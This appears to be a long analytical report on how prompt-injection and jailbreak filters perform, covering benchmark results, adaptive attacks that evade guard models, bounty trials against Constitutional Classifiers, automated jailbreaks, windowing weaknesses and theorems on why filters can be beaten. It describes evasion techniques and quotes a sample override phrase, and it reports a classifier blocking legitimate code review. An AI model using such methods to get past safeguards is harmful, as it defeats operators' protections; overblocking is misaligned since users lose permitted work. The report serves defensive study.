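| Detector | F1 on the ordinary test | Harmless security-related prompts blocked | Attacks with altered characters caught |
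|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | 0.966 | 46.2% | 96.5% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 98.8% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31.4% | 98.7% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 8.3% | 90.6% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 97.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.539 | 10.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 48.4% |

DeBERTa-v3, the detector with the highest F1 score, blocked almost a third of the harmless security-related prompts but only 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. The higher rate therefore does not predict how often it would wrongly block prompts in normal use. It matters most to organisations whose users often discuss security, such as software companies and universities.

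Shire and Kim then tried every threshold for the three detectors they had trained, but none gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while blocking no more than 10% of the security-related prompts. With F1 at 0.95 or above, DeBERTa-v3 blocked at least 22.6% of these prompts, and the other two did worse. In one run, 32% of the harmless prompts in the wider stress set scored 0.9 or higher. A threshold high enough to pass them would also pass many attacks.

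Detectors may flag harmless prompts because of individual words. The word-weight detector gives high weights to words such as "disregard", "system" and "hidden" because they are common in attacks, but people also use them when discussing attacks. A question about why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky received a score of 0.717. Shire and Kim suspect that the neural detectors rely on similar associations, but have not tested this directly. A simple list of patterns had the same problem, flagging 23% of the harmless prompts in the stress set while catching only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test.

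More training data reduced false alarms only on prompts similar to that data. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples containing security language and retrained the detectors. For DeBERTa-v3, false alarms fell from 48% to 0.1% on harmless prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from the public collections. If they had tested only on their own prompts, the problem would have seemed solved. They have not yet tried adding examples that resemble the public prompts.

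The detectors made different errors when the subject of the prompts changed. DistilBERT caught almost every attack phrased in medical, legal or financial language, but its recall fell to 0.435 on attacks phrased in programming terms. It also blocked about a quarter of harmless legal texts, although this rate varied widely between training runs. The word-weight detector had a recall of 0.916 on the programming attacks but blocked about as many harmless legal texts as DistilBERT.

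Changes of format also caused false alarms. The researchers wrapped harmless security-related prompts in a data format, padded them with other text or put an official-looking instruction in front. DeBERTa-v3 blocked 81% of the modified prompts. A purchasing department's filter would receive similar text whenever a document arrived with headers, form fields or instructions for completing an order.

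### Why published figures disagree

Prompt Guard 2 caught only 36.9% of the attacks in the ordinary PIDS-Bench test, whereas Meta reports a recall of 97.5% at a false alarm rate of 1%. Meta used its own private collection of jailbreaks and the threshold that gave that false alarm rate, while Shire and Kim used the default threshold. The definition of an attack probably also contributes to the gap. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to detect attacks that explicitly tell the model to disregard its instructions, but only 29% of the attacks in PIDS-Bench do this. The others include invented contexts and attempts to extract confidential text.

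The ranking of guard models can reverse depending on the test. Meta compared detectors on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents, allowing each to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%. Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks and ProtectAI's detector 22.2%. In PIDS-Bench, ProtectAI's detector caught 85.8% of attacks, more than twice as many as Prompt Guard 2. Operators should therefore test a guard on the documents their own system handles. Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard on examples from the application.

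### Altered spelling and characters

An attacker can replace letters with digits, use similar-looking letters from another alphabet, or insert invisible characters. People can still read the result, and large language models often can too, but it no longer matches a word list. A classifier may also divide the altered text into unfamiliar tokens. Prompt Guard 2 uses a modified tokenizer designed to resist extra spaces and broken-up words.

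Most of the detectors in PIDS-Bench handled such changes well. The three that Shire and Kim trained caught over 96% of 405 altered attacks, but their training data contained the same three kinds of alteration, so the result does not show whether they would recognise new ones. Prompt Guard 2 caught 32.4% of the altered attacks, compared with 36.9% of attacks in the ordinary test, so most of its misses on the altered attacks had little to do with spelling.

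*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that this training can be sensitive to detail. Its developers trained a small guard on Russian text with systematic letter substitutions. The test data treated six letters differently from the training data, so it contained substitutions the guard had not been trained on, and the developers had to align the two. After training on altered text, the guard wrongly flagged 13.9% of harmless requests with altered characters, compared with 1.6% of unaltered ones. Over successive rounds of training, reducing one kind of error on altered text repeatedly increased the other.

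### What stronger filters add

*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) compared three levels of filter in front of a simulated email assistant. The first was a keyword list. The second added patterns for role-play, encoded text and changes of topic, and the third added an analysis of the text's purpose. Wang wrote 250 attacks, 25 of each of ten types, and measured how many passed each filter.

| Share of attacks that passed | Keywords | With structural patterns | With analysis of intent |
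|---|---|---|---|
| All ten types | 56% | 43% | 36% |
| Assigning the model a new role | 68% | 28% | 12% |
| Emotional appeals | 56% | 56% | 44% |
| Encoded text or altered characters | 84% | 72% | 76% |

The stronger filters were much better at stopping attacks with typical wording, such as telling the model to play an unrestricted character. They helped less against emotional appeals, which look like ordinary messages, and least against encoded or altered text. Wang attributes this to the model's ability to decode text that the filter cannot. Decoding everything before inspection would be computationally demanding and error-prone, while blocking all encoded text would cause many false alarms.

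The figures are rough, since a single attack changes the result for its type by four percentage points. Encoded attacks succeeded slightly more often against the third filter than against the second, so the third may not have included all of the second's checks. The study also reports that 97.6% of attacks combining encoded text with emotional appeals would pass, but Wang calculated that number from a formula with an added bonus rather than measuring it. The study did not measure false alarms, so a filter could score well even if it also blocked legitimate emails.

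### When harmful documents are rare

Test sets such as PIDS-Bench contain about as many attacks as harmless prompts, while in real traffic attacks are usually rare. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a company receives one million documents, of which 100 are harmful. A filter with a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% catches 95 harmful documents, misses 5 and blocks 9,999 harmless ones. The same filter would have an F1 of 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents. On the company's documents, its F1 is 0.02, though its recall and false alarm rate are unchanged. Shire and Kim calculated the same effect for DeBERTa-v3: 89% of the prompts it blocks are attacks if one prompt in ten is an attack, but only 7% are if one in a thousand is.

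If an employee needs three minutes to check each blocked document, reviewing the company's 9,999 false alarms takes about 500 hours. Employees may start approving documents without reading them, so the operator has a strong reason to raise the threshold. If a higher threshold cuts the false alarm rate to 0.05% and recall to 60%, the filter blocks about 500 harmless documents but misses 40 harmful ones instead of 5.

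A higher threshold also makes deliberate evasion easier. Some harmful documents pass without disguise, and the rest, like the spam in Lowd and Meek's tests, need a smaller change in score to get through. The loss of recall can be small for familiar attacks. At a threshold that wrongly blocked 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, DeBERTa-v3 still caught 98.4% of the attacks in the ordinary test. An attacker who can test variants against the filter could also use attacks unlike those in the test.

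The company could keep the lower threshold and send only the blocked documents to a slower judge. If the judge cleared 95% of the false alarms and wrongly cleared 5% of the harmful documents, about 500 false alarms would remain and the company would still catch 90 harmful documents. The judge would read only about 1% of the traffic. This assumes that the judge does not make the same mistakes as the first filter, which is doubtful for harmless documents about prompt injection, since both might flag them. The judge never receives documents that the first filter passes, so an attacker still has to evade only the first filter.

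## Attackers who test and adapt: how well guarded language models hold up

PIDS-Bench and Meta's private collection of jailbreaks are fixed sets of attacks that people wrote before testing began. They measure how often a filter catches familiar kinds of attack, but a real attacker whose message fails can change it and send it again. An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs or adjusts it using knowledge of the defence or feedback from it.

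Even an attacker who learns nothing gains from repetition. Suppose a filter passes 1% of the variants of an attack, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n variants passes is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63% for 100 variants and 95% for 300. On a fixed test set, the same filter would appear to be 99% effective.

Attackers succeed even more often when they learn from each reply. In *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a program attacked four language models directly, and a single attempt at a forbidden request succeeded 8.5% of the time on average. With 120 attempts, at least one succeeded for 55.9% of requests, and for 72.4% if the program also updated itself between rounds.

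Fixed sets also overstate security when developers have trained the defence on the same kinds of attack, as with the altered characters in PIDS-Bench.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Four of the defences were separate filter models: Meta's Prompt Guard, Google's Model Armor, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard. Two others, Data Sentinel and MELON, try to detect attacks by checking how a language model behaves when it processes the input. Of the remaining six, three change the wording of the prompt and three retrain the protected model.

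The researchers attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work. Some methods calculated changes from the model's internal values, some trained an attacking program by rewarding its successes, and some repeatedly varied the best attempts so far. People also attacked many of the defences by hand.

Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Against two of the defences that change the wording of the prompt, the success rate was as low as 1% with fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a retrained model, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Among the filters, it was above 90% for Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Model Armor, and 71% for PIGuard. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

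These figures come from tests with a very capable attacker. The attacking program received each filter's verdict and confidence score, whereas someone who sends a document to a company normally receives neither. Nasr and colleagues also allowed large amounts of computing, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. The rates can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because each test followed the original developers' procedure.

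Many of the texts that got past the filters looked like ordinary office notices and contained no open attempt to override instructions. A filter could block them only by also blocking many real notices, and the filters already had more false alarms than the other defences. Many of these texts would also fall outside Prompt Guard's narrow definition of an attack.

More than 500 people took part in an online competition to break some of the same defences. They produced 123 successful injections against the filters, even in the strictest setting, and 69 against MELON. As a group, they broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search broke 69%. The comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. Even so, the result is the opposite of what happened with image classifiers, where simple programs found better attacks than any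 person could. This makes it harder to follow Carlini and Wagner's 2017 advice to test a detector against attackers who know how it works, because developers working with text cannot rely on a standard program to play the attacker.

### Constitutional Classifiers under attack

The best evidence in favour of filters comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check both what users ask and what the model answers. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype for money, of whom about 183 were active. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. Participants had to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

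The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. One had seemed to, but only because a fault in the surrounding software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Anthropic paid about $95,000 for partial successes.

This prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. The later version, which added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals, did not go through the same trial. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a different test to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues report 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody completed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the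 four a total of $55,000.

In January 2026 Sharma and colleagues, with Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei as lead researchers, published a successor called *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The older design judged questions and answers separately, and testers had found attacks in which neither looked harmful on its own. The new filter reads the two together. Because this took 50% more compute, the researchers added a first stage that uses little compute, examines all traffic and sends only suspicious conversations to the new filter. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that takes its input from inside the protected model. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

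The researchers counted a breach as high-risk if it produced sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk breaches | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| With a cheap first stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
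| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The saving in computing is large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The same page reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that compares the final system with the 0.38% rate published in 2025. Compared with the older design as rebuilt for the 2026 tests, refusals fell by about a third.

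The gain in security is less certain because there were so few breaches. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk breaches on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The system with the low-compute first stage would have had 1.7 on average, so a single breach gives little reason to think that the probe made the system safer. The one attack took 30 hours to find, and testers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of work.

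Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with the low-compute first stage, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests companies' safeguards by trying to break them. In February 2026, its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported a fully automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers. The program's only feedback was whether the filter had blocked each attempt. The average score on harmful questions not used to develop the attack rose from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with simple additional prompting. The attack took 660,000 queries and cost about $330. A similar attack on the input filter of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 75.6% after 800,000 queries and cost about $210.

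The experiment shows that two of the best filters in use have a weakness like the one that Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues proved for simpler classifiers in 2010. But the method took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The institute also used a basic jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals, and it considers such jailbreaks much easier to develop than attacks on the filters.

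### Why both sets of results can be right

A filter can become much harder to evade and still fail against a determined attacker, so the differences between these studies don't necessarily mean that one side tested badly. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a researcher who tests safeguards with several of the leading companies remarks that social media makes models look easy to break, while some company papers make them look hard to break. Computer Weekly reports that the British institute found a way around every system it tested, but that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models.

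The attackers had very different resources. Anthropic's paid testers worked mostly by hand for tens of hours each. Nasr and colleagues had automated search and access to the filters' scores, and UK AISI had hundreds of thousands of queries. Participants in Anthropic's public trial also got feedback from a grader, which told them whether an answer was good enough. Someone who wanted to build a weapon would have to follow the instructions to learn whether they worked.

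The filters also had to detect different things. Constitutional Classifiers cover one area of knowledge, and a detailed answer about making a nerve agent is dangerous whoever asks for it. An instruction in a document may be legitimate from one sender and an attack from another, and a prompt injection filter seldom has enough information to distinguish the two.

Broad filters also cause problems when harmless and harmful uses overlap. According to SecurityBrief UK, the filters on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, sort computer security activity into four groups. They block plainly malicious requests, such as those for ransomware, but also "high-risk dual use", which includes the penetration testing that companies commission on their own systems.

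Checking the output as well as the input can catch attacks that an input filter misses. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the prompts from their first bounty programme against several versions of the system. With safety training alone, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding an input filter reduced this to 2%, and adding an output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. The 14% figure is low partly because testers had often changed a question's meaning to get it past the filters. An output filter works well when the harm is in the text of the answer. It is less useful against an injected instruction to send a file, because the resulting action may look the same as one the user wanted.

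The criteria for success differ most of all. An injection attack succeeds if the model carries out one unwanted action, whereas Anthropic's headline results require one method to answer all the questions. In the first bounty programme, more than 30 reports contained a sufficiently detailed answer to the easiest question, and only four to the hardest. Anthropic's chart of the public trial shows 339 people passing the first question and four passing the eighth. If answering one question had been enough, the same trial would have counted as a failure of the filter. (The company may have counted as participants only those who passed the first question.)

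Sharma and colleagues defend the stricter criterion with a simple model of a weapons project that has many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, which was the best result of any tester, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a ten-step project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, assuming the steps are independent. That assumption makes the filter look stronger than it is, since an attacker who has found a good method can reuse it, and can look up some of the steps elsewhere. The software developer Simon Willison objected in 2025 that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions still reveals a worrying gap. The stricter criterion is reasonable for a project that needs every step, but it would be meaningless for prompt injection, where a single leaked file may be all the attacker wants.

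Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies have begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposal in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) scores how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little skill it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A successful jailbreak could therefore still score low. SecurityWeek describes one claim to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, to which Anthropic answered that getting past the model's own refusals does not switch off the separate safeguards, and that the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general, publicly available information.

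### Making adaptation expensive

An adaptive attacker needs many attempts, and an operator can make each one cost more by banning accounts. The companies had exempted UK AISI's accounts from bans, but the institute notes that repeated blocked requests would probably get a normal account closed. As a made-up example, if the filter had blocked half of the 660,000 queries and the company had closed each account after 100 blocked requests, the attacker would have needed about 3,300 accounts. The experiment does not show how much bans would have added to the $330.

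An attacker who spreads queries over thousands of accounts can keep each account below any limit. UK AISI therefore recommends monitoring traffic in batches, to detect patterns across many interactions that look harmless one at a time. It thinks defending by improving the classifier alone would be difficult, because its attack program is a general method that could be run again against the improved version. Anthropic and OpenAI have developed measures against this attack but have not published how well these work.

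Batch monitoring requires a company to keep records. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it retains customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this has hurt its relations with customers. A business that handles confidential documents may not accept this retention.

Bans and query limits also depend on the attacker having to practise on the operator's own system. Anyone can download Prompt Guard and test against it privately, as often as they like. Practising on a different filter can also work, as it sometimes did with Xu, Qi and Evans's disguised PDFs.

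Fast retraining limits how long a successful attack remains useful. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and trained a new classifier, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

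Like Lowd and Meek's experiment with retrained spam filters, this covers a single round. A rate of 99% against a known technique does not predict the rate against the next one. The episode happened even though Anthropic had reported thousands of hours of testing before the release and no universal jailbreak. SC Media adds that a public bounty programme of about 100,000 attempts produced two narrow jailbreaks. One outside partner tried 30 publicly known techniques, in effect a fixed test set, on the final version, and the model complied with none of the single-message requests. Other partners found a handful of jailbreaks.

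Not everyone agrees that the Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak at all. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report at Anthropic's request, says that Fable 5 refused to review some faulty code for security problems but fixed the code when asked. In a passage that Willison quotes, she argues that finding and fixing faults is the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders, and that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. On this view, the new classifier blocks legitimate work and hinders attackers only slightly, because weaker models could find the same faults in Anthropic's own tests.

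Anthropic replies that it deliberately sets the threshold low, creating what it calls a safety margin in which the filter also blocks requests that are probably harmless. An attack that barely gets past the filter then reaches only the margin, not the most dangerous abilities. The low threshold inconveniences users with ordinary requests.

### Limiting what a passed input can do

Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. For prompt injection, many security specialists go further and conclude that a filter should never be the only safeguard between a stranger's text and a harmful action. In one test, Anthropic's safeguards raised the share of injection attacks that Claude Opus 4 prevented from 71% to 89%. Willison wrote of this result in May 2025, "In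 application security, 99% is a failing grade." If 11% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

The model cannot serve as the boundary either, if David C is right that it has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. What remains is the ordinary software around the model, which decides what the model can read and what it can do. The expected damage from a set of attacks is

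attempts × share that pass the filter × share the model obeys × damage per success

An attacker can raise both shares by rewriting the text. The damage from each success depends on the powers the operator has given the model. If ordinary code limits those powers, nothing written in a document can extend them.

Suppose a purchasing department's assistant can read every supplier's offer and send email. A payload that gets past the filter might make it forward rival bids. If attackers make 1,000 attempts, the filter passes 10%, and the model follows 30% of those, 30 attempts succeed. At a hypothetical $50,000 for each leaked set of bids, the damage is $1.5 million. A filter that passed a tenth as many attempts would reduce this to $150,000, until the attackers found better disguises.

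Now suppose that the assistant receives one offer at a time and can't send anything. The worst a payload can do is make the assistant summarize that offer too favorably. If that wastes $500 of a buyer's time, the same 30 successes cost $15,000, even with the weaker filter. Better disguises would increase the number of successes but not the damage each one can do.

Such limits also make the assistant less useful. A company that wants software to answer its email has to let it read messages from strangers and send replies. The company could divide the work so that one part reads outside text but cannot act, and a separate part sends the replies. The second part must then rely on what the first passes on, which a payload may have influenced. Trail of Bits recommends asking a person to approve each sensitive action, but this protects the company only if the person reads what they are approving.

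Restricting the assistant does not prevent the flattering summary either, because the assistant has to be able to write summaries. A buyer can reduce that risk by reading the original offer before signing a large contract. For smaller contracts, the filter may be the only check. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. UK AISI recommends several layers of defence, so that security does not depend on one component that an attacker can directly optimise against.

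With weapons knowledge, the answer itself is harmful, so the company can't reduce the risk by removing tools such as email or payment access. It can still control who uses the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. The company can also control which model answers. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and sends the request to the less capable Opus 4.8. A false alarm then means the user gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, which makes a low blocking threshold easier to tolerate.

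## Filters that see less or compute less than the model

A guard model is usually much smaller than the model it protects, because screening a message would otherwise take about as much computation as answering it. Many guard models also read a long document in short pieces, while the protected model reads all of it at once. Both differences limit what a filter can detect, however well its developers train it. Banning accounts and limiting an assistant's powers make attacks less worthwhile, but they don't give the filter more information or computing power.

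### Scoring a long document in windows

Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time. To check an offer of 5,120 tokens, an operator splits it into ten windows, scores each one separately and takes the highest score:

S(x) = max(s(w₁), s(w₂), …, s(w₁₀))

Taking the maximum score across windows suits a payload that fits into one window. If one window scores 0.95 and the other nine score 0.05, the maximum is 0.95 but the average is only 0.14, so averaging would hide the payload. However, the maximum cannot reflect anything that depends on the document as a whole.

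Suppose invoice A fills ten windows. The first nine windows list items worth $9,000, and the last gives a total of $9,000. Invoice B has the same layout, with items and a total of $12,000. The filter passes both, so all 20 windows score below the threshold. Now someone replaces A's last window with B's, which makes the total $3,000 too high. Every window of the altered invoice comes from an invoice that passed, so its highest score is also below the threshold. The filter can block the altered invoice only if it also blocks A or B, which are both correct.

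The same applies to an instruction whose meaning depends on text elsewhere in the document. Better training cannot remove this limit, because the filter scores each window separately. Overlapping windows help when a boundary splits a payload, but two passages more than 512 tokens apart never appear in the same window. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Overflow*, found this weakness in deployed guard models.

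Splitting a document also increases false alarms, because each window is another chance for one. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, it flags about 10% of harmless ten-window documents. To get back to 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold until the filter flags only about 0.1% of harmless windows, which makes it miss more payloads.

Attacks can succeed more often in long documents even when the payload is a single passage. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt injection in paper reviews, job applications, code reviews and email threads of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model retrained to resist injection, rarely succeed in tests with short texts, but a simple attack that combined several known tricks succeeded every time in the long paper reviews. Attacks worked whether the payload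 was at the beginning, middle or end of a document.

A detector that checks what an AI agent's tools return usually doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't judge whether an instruction in an email fits the task. To test whether the request would help, Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave two general language models both the request and the tool's output. With thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms, they caught 57% and 55% of the injected outputs on the AgentDojo benchmark. The best of 15 dedicated detectors caught 82% without the request.

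Sheltron, one of the detectors, can accept the request, but its false alarm rate rose when it did, from 10.6% to 26.0% on harmless AgentDojo outputs and from 4.4% to 69.7% on a set of customer service tasks. Extra context seems to help only filters that have learned to use it, and Sheltron's developers may not have trained it to, since they had not documented this use.

### The cost of reading everything

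A guard model can avoid the window problem by reading the whole text at once, but this takes more computation. In a standard language model, each token can draw on every other token in the window, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the window's length. Reading 5,120 tokens in ten separate windows of 512 involves about 2.6 million pairs of tokens, while reading them in a single window involves about 26 million.

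A long window doesn't guarantee good detection either. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) hid requests for help with cyberattacks in large amounts of ordinary code, in inputs of up to about a million tokens, and asked different Gemini models to judge them. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of these long attacks, and the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55%. On short attacks, they missed 9% and 11%.

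### Time-lock puzzles

A filter that reads the whole text may still lack the computing power to work out what it means. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem using time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. The creator of such a puzzle can make it quickly and choose how long it takes to solve.

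The creator picks two prime numbers p and q, multiplies them to get n, and publishes n with a random number r. To solve the puzzle, one squares r, squares the result, and so on, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help. But the creator, who knows p and q, can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

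For example, let p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 1,000,000. Then n is 55, and the solver has to square a million times. The creator divides 2^1,000,000 by 40, which leaves a remainder of 16, and calculates 2^16 mod 55 = 31 with four squarings. This puzzle is useless in practice because anyone can factor 55, but if the primes are large enough, no publicly known method finds them in a reasonable time.

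The solution can also serve as a key that encrypts a message. The recipient can read the message, but only after doing the work.

### The theorem and the idea behind it

Ball and colleagues start with a generator G of harmless prompts, which stands for ordinary users, and a language model M. G can be any generator whose prompts are varied enough, and M can be any model. For every such pair, there exist a modified model M′ and a generator G′ of disguised prompts such that:

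- for every harmful request in a chosen set, M′ responds to the disguised version almost exactly as M would respond to the plain one;
- M′ behaves exactly like M on almost all prompts from G;
- if the puzzles are secure, no filter that runs much faster than M′ can distinguish the disguised prompts from harmless ones, except with a very small advantage over guessing.

A single choice of M′ and G′ defeats every such filter, including one whose designer knows how G′ works.

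The proof relies on the fact that language models choose each token at random from the likely candidates, so the random numbers behind a text can carry information. G′ replaces these numbers with a puzzle and an encrypted request, both made to look random, so the resulting prompt reads like any other from G. M′ recovers the numbers from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

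The filter can compute the same numbers, but it doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the numbers look random. If a fast filter could distinguish them from random numbers, someone could use it to learn about the solution without solving the puzzle, which contradicts the assumption that the puzzle is secure. In the earlier notation, f(x) and g(x) are identical, and the filter fails only because it can't do enough computation.

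A filter that rewrites prompts instead of blocking them faces a similar limit. Ball and colleagues connect this limit to watermarks, hidden signals that a model leaves in its text. If a watermark survives a certain kind of edit, a disguised request can survive a filter that makes only edits of that kind.

### How far the theorem reaches

No commercial model is known to search its prompts for hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues admit that M′ is contrived. They argue that an outside filter, which has no access to a model's internals, ought to work for every model, so a single counterexample rules out a guarantee. They add that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network.

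This is a good argument against promising that a filter will always work, but it doesn't estimate how often a particular filter fails to protect a particular model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further, reporting that any safety system with fewer computational resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities. The theorem establishes only that some models have this weakness.

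The theorem also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. The filter's running time must grow more slowly than t^ε, where ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5, a puzzle of a million squarings would defeat filters that take far fewer than a thousand steps. The theorem doesn't cover a filter that uses a tenth of the model's computation, because t/10 eventually exceeds t^ε.

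In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, a later version of the paper, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) nevertheless conclude that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability". That conclusion would need the stronger assumption that nobody can solve the puzzle in much less than t steps. Cryptographers believe this about repeated squaring but have not proved it. A large quantum computer would break this kind of puzzle, though other kinds may withstand one.

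The 2026 version adds small experiments with two guard models, in which encoded requests generally got through more often than plain ones. These results support the premise that a guard may be unable to decode text that the model can. But the encodings were simple, and a better guard could learn to read them, unlike a time-lock puzzle, which no fast filter could learn to solve.

### Outputs, programs and requests in parts

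A filter on the model's answers has more information than an input filter because it can read both the question and the answer. Ball and colleagues proved that these filters are limited too. For every model, there exist a modified model and a measure of harm such that the modified model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's answers. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, because extracting the harmful content from an answer takes far more time than the filter has.

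Both the model and the measure of harm are constructed for the proof. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Instructions for a weapon are closer to the easy case, because the user has to be able to understand them.

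Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had already argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can reliably judge what a text means. They start from Rice's theorem, proved in 1953. It shows that if some programs have a certain behaviour, such as never deleting a file, and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. Language models read and write programs, so a filter that had to recognise every malicious program would have to solve an undecidable problem.

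Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not technically apply to real computers. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is right about every program, a limit that applies to virus scanners too. A filter can still judge many programs correctly and block those it cannot judge, though this causes false alarms.

The result on outputs does hold for texts of limited length. If the model can encrypt its answer with a method that only it and the user know, any harmless-looking answer might be a harmful one in disguise, so a filter that must be certain has to allow everything or nothing. The time-lock argument does not need this shared secret.

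Glukhov and colleagues also describe splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. For example, a program that secretly records what someone types consists of components with ordinary uses, and a user could ask for each in a separate conversation. A more powerful filter doesn't help, because no single conversation contains the harmful request, and the model doesn't receive it either. The method is of little use to someone who doesn't know which parts to request and how to assemble them. A provider can look for patterns across conversations, as UK AISI recommends for another reason.

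### Filters as capable as the model

If the filter has as much computing power as the model, the time-lock argument no longer applies. Kramár and colleagues point out that such a filter could double the cost of running the system. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted model at all, and how developers would make sure the filter itself is trustworthy. They also show that even a much stronger filter fails if the attacker and the model share a secret key.

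A filter as capable as the model it protects still makes errors. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged requests meant for Gemini 2.5 Flash, it missed 21% of the attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories and blocked 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34% of the rewritten attacks and blocked 7% of the harmless questions.

An operator can save money by using the large filter only for doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues accepted a cheap classifier's decision when its score was very high or very low, and sent the remaining cases, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the uncertainty was large. An attack still gets through if the cheap classifier scores it as clearly harmless.

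### Checking answers as the model writes them

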